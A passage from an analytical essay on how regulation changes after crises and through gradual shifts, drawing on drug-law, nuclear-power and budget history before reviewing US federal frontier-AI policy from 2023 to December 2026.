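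The elixir case also fits poorly with the usual explanation of how disasters lead to regulation. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event rouses public opinion and the outcry makes politicians regulate. Scholars have set this narrative against the theory that industries capture their regulators. The public did hear about the elixir through newspaper and radio warnings, but Cavers says they knew little or nothing about the bill. Five months after it passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. The pressure seems to have come from a much smaller group: the FDA, a few members of Congress, and the national women's organisations, whose work Cavers describes as persistent and effective. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history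 of the FDA, emphasises how the agency's own staff exploited opportunities to widen their influence.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors there and in other countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It damaged the limbs and organs of around 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in November 1961. The harm built up over years and across many countries, so the epidemic fits Birkland's definition badly, but the news of it does fit.

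In the United States, the 1938 law kept thalidomide off the market. The Merrell company applied to sell the drug in September 1960. Applications took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, but Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept sending Merrell's back as incomplete. Merrell had meanwhile handed out tablets for "trials" to more than a thousand doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the country.

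Again, a bill already existed before the crisis. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959, mostly about prices. His 1961 bill would have cut back drug patents and made companies prove that their products worked. In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee removed most of what he wanted, with help from the Kennedy administration. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. The administration changed sides, the Senate passed a much stronger bill in August by 78 votes to 0, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

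The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to show by well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA now had to approve each drug, whereas before a company could sell a drug if the agency did not object. Researchers had to get patients' consent to trials, with some exceptions. The final law left out Kefauver's patent proposals.

Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a rule about effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The rules on consent and trials did address what Merrell had done, but the main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, addressed a concern that had come up in Kefauver's hearings long before. The 1938 remedy fitted the disaster and was not in the bill beforehand, whereas the main 1962 remedy was already in the bill and didn't fit the disaster particularly well. A crisis can therefore get a law passed without having much to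 do with what the law says, which makes the 1962 case a little worrying for anyone who hopes that a disaster will produce the right rules.

### Sweden after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Sweden is a good test of the theory because it responded quite differently to two nuclear accidents abroad.

Nuclear power was the most divisive issue in Swedish politics before Three Mile Island. The Centre Party opposed it, and the Social Democrats, then in opposition, supported it. Within days of the accident, the Social Democrats accepted a referendum they had previously resisted, with an election due that September. Voters got three options in March 1980, and Pawlik and Zylka (2026) note that all three included a long-term plan to phase out nuclear power. The two milder options, which let Sweden finish its twelve reactors first, took 58 per cent between them. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date.

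Daniel Nohrstedt, a Swedish political scientist, used internal government documents to study why the parties had agreed to the referendum. His thesis, *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft*, weighs three explanations: the accident strengthened the anti-nuclear minority, it taught politicians something about reactors, or party leaders acted strategically. It found more support for strategy than for learning, although the case looks like a crisis overturning a policy. The referendum let party leaders keep a question that divided the Social Democrats and their voters out of an election campaign.

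Chernobyl, in April 1986, was much worse, and its fallout landed on Sweden. The government still decided not to speed up the phase-out as a whole, although the simple version of the theory predicts that the worse accident would have the larger effect. Nohrstedt attributes the decision to a mixture of strategy and a fairly sober assessment of what the accident implied for Swedish reactors. Parliament voted in 1988 to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it dropped those dates in 1991.

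Sweden was slow to carry out the phase-out. Six of its twelve reactors started up after Three Mile Island, the last of them in 1985. Ten were still running in 2010, when parliament voted to allow new ones (Holmberg and Hedberg 2017, *The Will of the People?*). From 2014 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens leaned against new reactors, but Sweden is now planning them again. The accident produced a national vote and a firm date, and the goal changed on paper in 1980. But the policy tools and the reactors never changed to match, so the Swedish case fails the test for a third-order change.

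### Which crises get counted

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, compares how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures without real action, through transparency rules and stronger incentives, to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. In their concluding chapter, Balleisen and colleagues note that people often say crises spur regulation and that a large literature supports the claim, but their cases make it hard to treat this as a general rule. Even neighbouring countries can respond differently to the same event. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut eight reactors within months and set an end date for the rest, while France kept its nuclear programme.

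Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont introduce fourteen newer studies, which give a similar picture for migration, budgets, defence and the pandemic. Some support the crisis view. Shafi and Mallinson found that policy in 80 countries moved in similarly sharp jumps during Covid-19, whether or not a country was federal or had many parties, which suggests that a large enough emergency can override the usual obstacles to change. Other contributors found governments falling back on routine. Cavalieri found that the eurozone crisis led to cuts and the pandemic to investment, so crises don't always push policy in the same direction. Few of these studies are about regulating a technology, so their findings may not apply directly to it.

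The crisis view seems so obvious partly because of a mistake in how people collect the evidence. They start with famous laws and look backwards for a disaster, which statisticians call selecting on the outcome. This method can show that disasters often come before laws, but a forecaster needs to know how often disasters lead to laws. Suppose a country passed ten major safety laws in a century, eight of them after a disaster, but had two hundred comparable disasters in that time. Only 4 per cent of the disasters led to a law, so a person who had just lived through one would be wrong to expect legislation.

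In 1930 a poisonous additive in Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine that people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed tens of thousands of Americans. The elixir had far fewer victims seven years later, yet Congress passed no new drug law in response to the 1930 poisonings. The comparison isn't perfect, because most of the Jamaica ginger victims survived and many were poor men who had been drinking illegally. Still, no reform bill existed in 1930, and according to Cavers successive administrations had ignored the FDA's complaints about the old Act.

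The crisis view also fails to explain the many laws that had no disaster behind them. *History of Federal Regulation*, a page by critics of the FDA, lists nineteen major federal laws on drugs, devices and related products from 1902 to 1992. The best-known disasters account for only a handful of them. The 1984 law that opened the market to cheaper generic drugs and the 1992 law that lets the FDA charge companies for reviews both changed the system considerably. The 1992 law came largely from complaints that the agency was too slow.

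The claim that crises lead to reform may be partly true by definition. In their introduction, Balleisen and colleagues describe a stage after the event in which elites and the public interpret it and come to agree that it was a crisis. If they are more likely to agree when a reform follows, then reform helps determine which events count as crises. Wilder and Howlett's worry about anomalies applies here too. Birkland's criteria help because a researcher can apply them on the day of the event, before anyone knows whether reform will follow.

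### What the successful cases had in common

In the cases where a disaster did change the regime, three conditions keep turning up.

The first is a proposal that was ready or nearly ready. Copeland's bill was four years old when the elixir deaths began, so legislators could add the new clause to it. Kefauver's bill was about a year old in the summer of 1962 and grew out of hearings that had begun in 1959. Germany had already legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002, so in 2011 its government was returning to a plan it had only recently loosened. Hall made much the same point about monetarism.

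The second condition is an arrangement that people can blame and that the proposal would replace. In 1937 the absurd legal basis for the seizures led people to blame the 1906 Act. The FDA had tracked down the drug with its existing powers, so giving it more seemed a natural step. In Germany people blamed Angela Merkel's decision, a few months earlier, to let the reactors run longer. In 1979 and 1986 Swedish politicians were responding to accidents in foreign reactors under foreign supervision, and no Swedish agency had obviously failed. After 2008 the blame moved from the banks to public spending, and the regime survived.

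The third, and the best supported, is an organised advocate, as Birkland found. The advocate needn't be a mass movement. Women's organisations played this role in the 1930s, as did officials inside the FDA.

These conditions come from a small number of past cases, most of which led to regulatory change, so they may suffer from a milder form of the selection error just described. They do distinguish the elixir from the ginger poisoning, and hurricanes from oil spills. They would be more convincing if somebody wrote them down before a disaster and then checked them against what followed.

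### Acting before the disaster

If disasters only create an opportunity, a government might prepare while it waits for a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contains the main case against waiting. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024 from three senior academics and policy experts, who published it in June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill.

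Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the internet. Early choices by engineers and officials become hard to undo because later systems, businesses and habits grow up around them. A government therefore has a limited time in which it can easily shape a technology, and that time may run out before any disaster occurs. Some of the possible harms from frontier AI might also be irreversible, so a rule made afterwards would be too late. Bommasani and colleagues accept that experts disagree about how likely such harms are, but argue that evidence can include modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparison with earlier technologies, as well as records of past injuries. Massengill's elixir illustrates the point, since published papers contained evidence that the solvent was poisonous before the first patient took it, but nobody at the company had read them.

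Acting early has a drawback, because lock-in applies to rules as much as to technology. Firms, officials and habits adapt to an early law even if it is a poor one. The drafters of 1933 had a practical reason to leave out licensing, since Cavers thought nobody yet knew how to run such a system across the whole field. A legislature that acts early on frontier AI has the same problem, because researchers are still inventing the tests.

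The California group's recommendations partly address this, because most of them would produce information and leave stricter controls for later. The group favours disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and thresholds that officials can revise. Rules like these cost less than stricter controls if the risks turn out to be small. After a disaster, they would also give investigators a record of what the developer had known and when.

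## The view that attention, venues and small steps cause the shift

Large changes in regulation sometimes happen without a disaster, or while most experts still think the old policy is sound. Two groups of political scientists have tried to explain these changes. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones study who is paying attention to an issue and which institution is handling it. Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen, James Mahoney and others study how small changes to rules add up over many years.

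### Why policies stay still and then jump

Baumgartner and Jones named their theory punctuated equilibrium after the idea in evolutionary biology that species barely change for long periods and then change quickly. They argue that political leaders can attend to only a few issues at once and leave the rest to small groups of specialists, usually some agency staff, a few legislators and the industry, who work out of public view.

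Sometimes one interest dominates such a community and holds what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. The monopoly needs a venue, meaning an institution with the authority to decide, and a favourable policy image, meaning the usual way of describing the issue, which mixes facts with feeling. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how insiders keep other people away by saying that the problem is mostly solved, or by making it sound dull or too technical for outsiders. When somebody does complain, the specialists make a small adjustment that eases the pressure, a process called negative feedback.

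Positive feedback starts when outsiders succeed in redescribing an issue. The new description gives another institution a reason to claim the issue, that institution's hearings bring more press coverage, and the coverage attracts more critics. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, give the example of crime in the United States. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues admit that nobody can say which of the three trends was the main cause.

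Critics who lose in one venue can try another, which political scientists call venue shopping. The United States has many venues because the powers of its committees, agencies, courts and states overlap, and people who want AI rules have used state legislatures in this way. The overlap usually makes change hard, since any of these bodies can obstruct it. But once several of them start competing for control of an issue, the old monopoly over it can end quickly.

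### American nuclear power

Baumgartner and Jones developed much of the theory by studying civilian nuclear power. After the Second World War, Congress gave responsibility for it to the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed reactors, and to a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that generally wanted more of them. The electric utilities were the third partner.

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their best-known book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) list the records they collected on nuclear power and seven other issues, including pesticides and smoking. They used indexes to magazines and the *New York Times* to count articles and classify their tone, and records of congressional hearings to see which committees had taken up an issue and how friendly those committees were to the industry. They added regulatory data, share prices and "reality checks", their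 term for figures on the underlying problem, so that they could compare the attention an issue got with how bad it was.

They write that in 1955 Americans expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, about four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the public thought nuclear power dangerous and "somehow devious". Press coverage had turned critical first, around the end of the 1960s, and congressional hearings grew more frequent and more hostile over the following years.

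Opponents' first venue was inside the monopoly, at the Commission's own formal hearings. By law, the Commission had to hold a hearing before permitting construction, even if nobody objected, and offer another before a plant could run. Local groups and dissenting scientists used these hearings to question the Commission's staff. They also went to court, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that a recent statute required the Commission to weigh environmental effects properly. Some states also tried to regulate plants themselves. Minnesota set tighter radiation limits than the federal ones for its Monticello plant but lost in court, because federal law preempted state rules on radiation safety. In 1976 California got around this by barring new plants until the federal government had approved a method of disposing of the waste. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1983 because California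 had given economic reasons for it.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, a law-journal article of the time, examines the criticism behind this decision and whether the commission's successor would guard the public interest any better. In 1977 Congress also closed the Joint Committee. Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of event subsystem collapse. Their definition, reproduced in Hudson's *Subsystem collapse*, covers any reorganisation that lets people who don't support an industry intrude on policy in critical ways. They recognise degrees of collapse.

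Congress had replaced the regulator before the accident happened, which fits the crisis view poorly. The case also fits poorly with the view that policy shifts when experts change their minds. Lichter, a political scientist writing in 1983, found that most scientific experts still supported nuclear power after the public had turned against it. Hall reports much the same of British government economists in 1979.

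Other explanations have some force. In tests at a federal site in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model reactor core, which gives some support to the view that accumulated anomalies cause the shift. Utilities also had their own reasons to cancel plants, because construction costs were climbing and demand for electricity slowed after 1973. Scholars still argue about how much of the extra cost came from stricter licensing. Changes in image and venue therefore explain who regulated reactors, and how strictly, better than they explain why utilities stopped ordering them. The federal government as a whole didn't turn against reactors either. Congress moved the job of promoting them to a different agency, which continued it.

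### One process or three

Hall argues that officials produce the small changes by learning and adjusting, while politics produces the large ones. Baumgartner (2012) suggests in *Discrediting the Status Quo* that a single process may produce both. He compares yearly changes in US federal spending at three levels: about sixty detailed categories from 1947 to 2008 (nearly 4,000 changes), seventeen broader categories over the same years (just over 1,000 changes), and the whole federal budget since 1791 (197 changes).

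All three sets of figures have the same shape. Most changes are small, and in the detailed categories the large majority lie between a 5 per cent cut and a 15 per cent rise. But very large changes are far more common than they would be on a bell curve. On a bell curve, a change five standard deviations from the average happens about once in 1.7 million cases, so 4,000 cases should contain none. The budget data regularly include changes many standard deviations from the average. When war broke out with Britain in 1812, for instance, federal spending rose from $134 million to $332 million in one year (in 2010 dollars).

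Baumgartner argues that decision-makers at every level start from last year's policy and keep it until something discredits it. He takes this partly from the political scientist John Padgett, whose 1980 model of budgeting includes a number for an analyst's confidence in the earlier estimate. In a simplified version, suppose a programme gets $100 million and new evidence suggests it needs $150 million. An analyst who trusts the old figure enough to give it 95 per cent of the weight will propose $102.5 million, and one who gives it 20 per cent will propose $140 million. Baumgartner thinks trust in an existing policy falls by degrees, which is why he doubts that Hall's three orders need three explanations.

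Trust can fall without a crisis. American divorce law changed in the 1960s and 1970s because professional norms had changed, with little public argument and no single event to focus attention. While trust lasts, defenders of a policy can dismiss almost any reform as a "risky scheme" with unforeseeable side effects. Baumgartner and several co-authors found this to be one of the most common arguments in Washington. It has some merit, since most reforms do have side effects, but it stops working once nearly everyone agrees that the existing policy is unacceptable.

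The budget figures are weaker evidence against Hall than they seem. Spending is a poor measure of goals. Pension spending can double because people live longer, and a legislature can turn a programme to a new purpose without spending more. Different causes can also produce curves of the same shape. Baumgartner notes that wars seem to explain many of the jumps in the whole budget but may not explain those at lower levels. The figures do show that policy changes don't come in three natural sizes, so we can't tell from a change's size whether it is first-, second- or third-order.

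In 2024, Segal and Baumgartner re-examined budget changes, looking at runs of years instead of single years. Almost 65 per cent of changes belonged to runs of four years or more, and about a fifth of the runs in which budgets grew produced 80 per cent of the total increase. Both long and short runs still showed a mixture of tiny and huge changes. But a lot of change in government evidently comes from steady movement, which researchers miss when they look at one year at a time.

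### Layering, drift and conversion

Streeck, Thelen and Mahoney study this steady movement, and object to theories that divide history into long calm periods and short ruptures. According to Hall's *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, a later essay in a book edited by Mahoney and Thelen, they argue that change can be continuous and that small adjustments can end up transforming an institution. They distinguish several ways this happens.

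Layering means adding new rules without removing the old ones. The 1969 environmental statute that opponents used against the Atomic Energy Commission is an example. It made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Congress left the nuclear licensing system in place, and on paper it had hardly changed since the 1950s. But every licence now also needed a review of questions that the Commission had not previously had to consider, and states shared authority over environmental matters.

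Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world around it has changed. A 1986 US privacy law required police to get a warrant to read emails that a provider had stored for up to 180 days, but let them use a subpoena or a lesser court order for older ones. At the time, people downloaded their mail, and Congress regarded anything left on a server for six months as more or less abandoned. By the late 2000s, millions of people kept years of correspondence online, so the law's protection had shrunk a great deal without Congress voting to reduce it.

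Conversion means that officials put an old rule to a new purpose. Baumgartner describes an example in US competition policy, though he doesn't use the word. From the early 1970s, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division hired more economists relative to lawyers. By Ronald Reagan's first term, these economists had reached senior posts, and with the help of new political appointees they changed policy significantly. The division began to judge mergers mainly by their effect on prices and efficiency, and gave less weight to size itself. The main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, did not change.

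Small steps could build on each other in two ways. Hall notes in a later essay that people often prefer the existing rules because they can't predict how they would fare under new ones, and that experience reassures them more than theory does. A modest scheme that works therefore makes a bigger one easier to accept. Each reform also leaves behind organisations that affect who can mobilise for or against the next one. Both effects help to explain why layers sometimes grow, but they can equally favour the old arrangement, which has its own organisations and track record.

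### Partial change in Britain

Oliver and Pemberton revise Hall's sequence because British governments often adopted only part of a new paradigm. In their version, even when new ideas fail to prevail inside government, officials can go back to experimenting and keep the parts they find useful.

Britain left the gold standard in 1931, and the Treasury relied on low interest rates to revive private investment. That seemed to work until output fell by 10 per cent in 1937–38. Keynes and his allies campaigned through pamphlets, journalists, pressure groups and sympathetic politicians. The Treasury responded by adopting a regional policy and controls on overseas investment, but it did not accept high employment as a goal until the war, which brought Keynesian economists into government and gave the state control of much of the economy. By 1950 both the goals and the instruments of policy had changed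 decisively. The deciding fight had taken place among officials, whereas Hall's account leads one to expect a contest between parties.

The absorption went less far after the 1960s growth plan collapsed. The planning council survived but never took over. Oliver and Pemberton describe it as "bolted onto" institutions that were otherwise unchanged.

Both episodes support the idea that governments absorb paradigms in pieces, but not the stronger idea that the pieces eventually add up to a full shift by themselves. Oliver and Pemberton's contrast between the war and the 1960s suggests that an outside shock is needed to complete the shift. Two episodes can't settle the matter, and one includes a world war, which would have disrupted almost any policy. Even so, a gradualist has to explain why the Treasury could hold out for so long.

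### What would count against each theory

Unlike the other views, Baumgartner and Jones's theory implies that a technology's public image should worsen and new venues should open before the main policy changes, whether or not a disaster has occurred or experts have lost confidence. The change should then be fast, and large relative to its trigger. Evidence against the theory would include a government rewriting its goals while press coverage stays positive and the same agency stays in charge, or an industry keeping its old rules for decades after losing its good reputation and its protected venue.

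It is easier to test whether events happen in the order the theory predicts than whether they have the cause it proposes. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, in which a landslide may follow a heavy blow or the slow addition of single grains. If a sudden policy change can start either way, the theory does not predict when one will happen. Their prediction about institutions is more exact. The more obstacles an institution puts between a problem and a decision, the less its output should follow the public's priorities. Their comparison of American institutions supports this.

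Gradualists expect old rules to stay on the books while their practical effects change, with no single step that looks decisive. This view would be wrong if governments added new rules on top of old ones for many years without changing how they ranked their goals, as Hall found with first- and second-order changes in Britain. It would also be wrong if governments usually changed that ranking by repealing the old framework all at once.

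Critics of gradualism object that it can fit any outcome. A legislature adding a rule counts as layering, a legislature doing nothing counts as drift, and officials reading an old law in a new way counts as conversion. Critics argue that because a historian can always find one of the three after the fact, the terms don't explain why one outcome occurred rather than another.

Mahoney and Thelen reasonably reply that the type of change depends on whether defenders of the old rule can block a formal change and how much room officials have in interpreting or enforcing it, both of which a researcher can establish beforehand. If defenders can block change, they predict that reformers will add a layer to a tight rule, which leaves officials little room, and that a loose rule will drift. If defenders are weak, they predict that officials will convert a loose rule and reformers will replace a tight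 one.

The Sherman Act, with its broad ban on restraints of trade, fits the theory's forecast for conversion quite well. The email law of 1986 does not fit the theory, because its 180-day limit was about as tight as a rule can be, yet the law drifted.

A gradualist who correctly forecasts the type of change must still predict separately whether the changes will add up to new goals. For frontier AI, a gradualist might predict that voluntary safety frameworks will create a body of auditors and specialist officials, who will persuade legislators to make the frameworks binding and give somebody the power to reject a bad one. That prediction will have failed if, in ten years, companies are still publishing frameworks and nobody can reject one.

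## What the US federal government did about frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

In early December 2026, as in 2023, no federal law let an American official reject an AI company's safety framework, or even required the company to have one. In between, the federal government did a great deal about frontier AI, nearly all of it through presidential orders, agreements and letters, and it withdrew its two strongest measures. Some online summaries call the government's 2026 review of new models mandatory, but the official text shows that it is not.

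### Order 14110 and its repeal

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had voluntarily committed to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required any company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft of the model, and the results of its safety tests. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

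The duty was only to report information, so a company whose tests showed that its model could help someone build a weapon could still release the model without permission after reporting the result. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

Government testing was voluntary even under Biden. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to get access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover some frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

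President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled dozens of Biden's other actions. Three days later he signed another order that made American dominance in AI the goal of policy and told officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal. The reporting duty ended, but the testing institute continued, and in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

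### The campaign against state laws

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Most of it was about removing regulation, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. It also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The recommendation was compatible with an innovation-first regime because companies could still decline to be evaluated.

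The administration spent more effort on stopping the states from regulating. In the spring of 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. In December Trump tried again with an executive order. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

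The National Policy Framework for AI, which the White House sent to Congress in March 2026, recommended that Congress override burdensome state laws and advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. It dealt only briefly with the risks from frontier models, calling for security agencies to understand what the models could do and, in wording quoted by the Congressional Research Service, to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry.

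Up to this point, the five questions were easy to answer. Officials saw regulation as the problem and speed as the goal, and they directed their new tools (lawsuits and funding threats) at other governments that wanted to regulate. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes "a remarkable shift" since then, most noticeable in what Trump's officials said and did after months of dismissing concerns about national security.

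### The draft that Trump dropped

In May CAISI made further voluntary testing agreements with developers. The White House was also drafting an executive order on the strongest models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, who had until recently been the White House's lead AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June.

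BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the draft order with the signed one and found two notable differences. The draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days, though some people in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the commerce secretary to the chain of consultation, which in the draft went straight to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the signing a minor win for the industry. He said Sacks had won the battle over the delay and "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

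In Hall's terms, going from 90 days to 30 is a first-order change. It is also one of the few places in the record where an outsider can see that speed and caution conflicted and that speed mostly prevailed.

### What section 3 of Order 14409 does

Order 14409 opens with the administration's usual position, that the United States leads because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then adds that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". Much of the order is about defending government computer systems, including through a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can find and fix software flaws together. Section 3 covers frontier models.

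Clause 3(a) of the order sets up the classified cyber tests that decide which models count as covered frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking and electronic-spying agency, must consult other officials before deciding whether a model is covered. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside the order.

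Clause 3(b) tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners would get the model early so they could use it to protect things like banks and power grids.

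The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer five. The period also ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which would normally happen before the public release, so the order doesn't create a 30-day pause before the public gets a model. Section 3 doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. They can tell the company, but the section gives them no power to delay the release.

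Clause 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so the review is not mandatory. The clause limits only how section 3 may be read and does not restrict agencies' powers under other laws. If an older statute allowed an official to stop a company from distributing a model, clause 3(c) would not prevent that.

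Biden's Order 14110 required companies only to report. Trump's Order 14409 places no obligations on companies, but it invites the government to examine the model itself, with secret tests that probably only an intelligence agency could write. Biden's order used computing power as a rough sign of danger in general, including biological weapons and loss of human control, while Trump's uses a direct test of one danger. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a continuing move from AI safety towards AI security.

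The Service also says the review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. Funding is another problem, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically asked for funds for it.

### The June directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed how much clause 3(c) left open. In a letter on 12 June, it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it switched both models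 off for everybody, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company that they acted after learning of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 is built on Mythos, and the safeguards are meant to keep ordinary users from using Mythos's cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one narrow case and would get similar results from models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

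People who follow AI policy disagreed about the motive for the directive. Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them from being used in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is fighting in court. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had brought it on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release.

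OpenAI's experience that month is a reason to doubt that a grudge was the only motive. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and put off the full public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company did not consider the process quite optimal. But a grudge may still explain why the government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request.

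The Commerce Department let a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Commerce Department terminated export controls* classes the episode as an 18-day export ban. According to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the ban if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

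This arrangement fits neither regime neatly. Anthropic took on duties that look like risk governance, and it had reason to fear breaking them. But the government negotiated those duties with Anthropic alone, and they don't apply to its competitors. Officials had a similar difficulty with the elixir of 1937, which they could seize only because of its label. In both cases the government used a law written for another purpose because Congress had not written one that addressed the danger.

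### Access, secrecy and code-breaking

In July the government's role seemed to grow again. Anthropic had been choosing which organisations could use Mythos through a scheme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar one called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was now dictating who got access, under a programme named Gold Eagle (summarised in Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Order 14409 had described developers and government choosing trusted partners together. If CNBC's sources are right, the government had taken over the final say within about six weeks of the order.

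The voluntary framework was due by 1 August, and a White House official said it was complete on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House had still not published the final version on 10 September, when CBS News reported on the framework. Under the order, the threshold for covered models is classified, but the framework is not. According to Axios, the official said the White House does not share a document with everybody merely because it is unclassified.

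One argument for the secrecy is that a public threshold for hacking ability might help an adversary, or a developer who wanted to stay just below it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing which models the government covers, whether any company has declined, or what the government does with a bad result. Without those facts, they can't tell whether the scheme is voluntary in practice.

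On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had made a much more intrusive request some weeks earlier. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank transactions and private messages. The day before the report, the agency had publicly urged a quick move to new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), which summarizes the story, notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

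Anthropic (2026) published the companies' own account, a joint statement with OpenAI, on 5 December. According to the statement, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were also strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks. The statement does not announce a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, which seems to be a polite way of refusing to pause.

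VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked the labs to pause, though it's unclear whether all of them did, and that it has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed reports on 8 December that it had asked for a pause.

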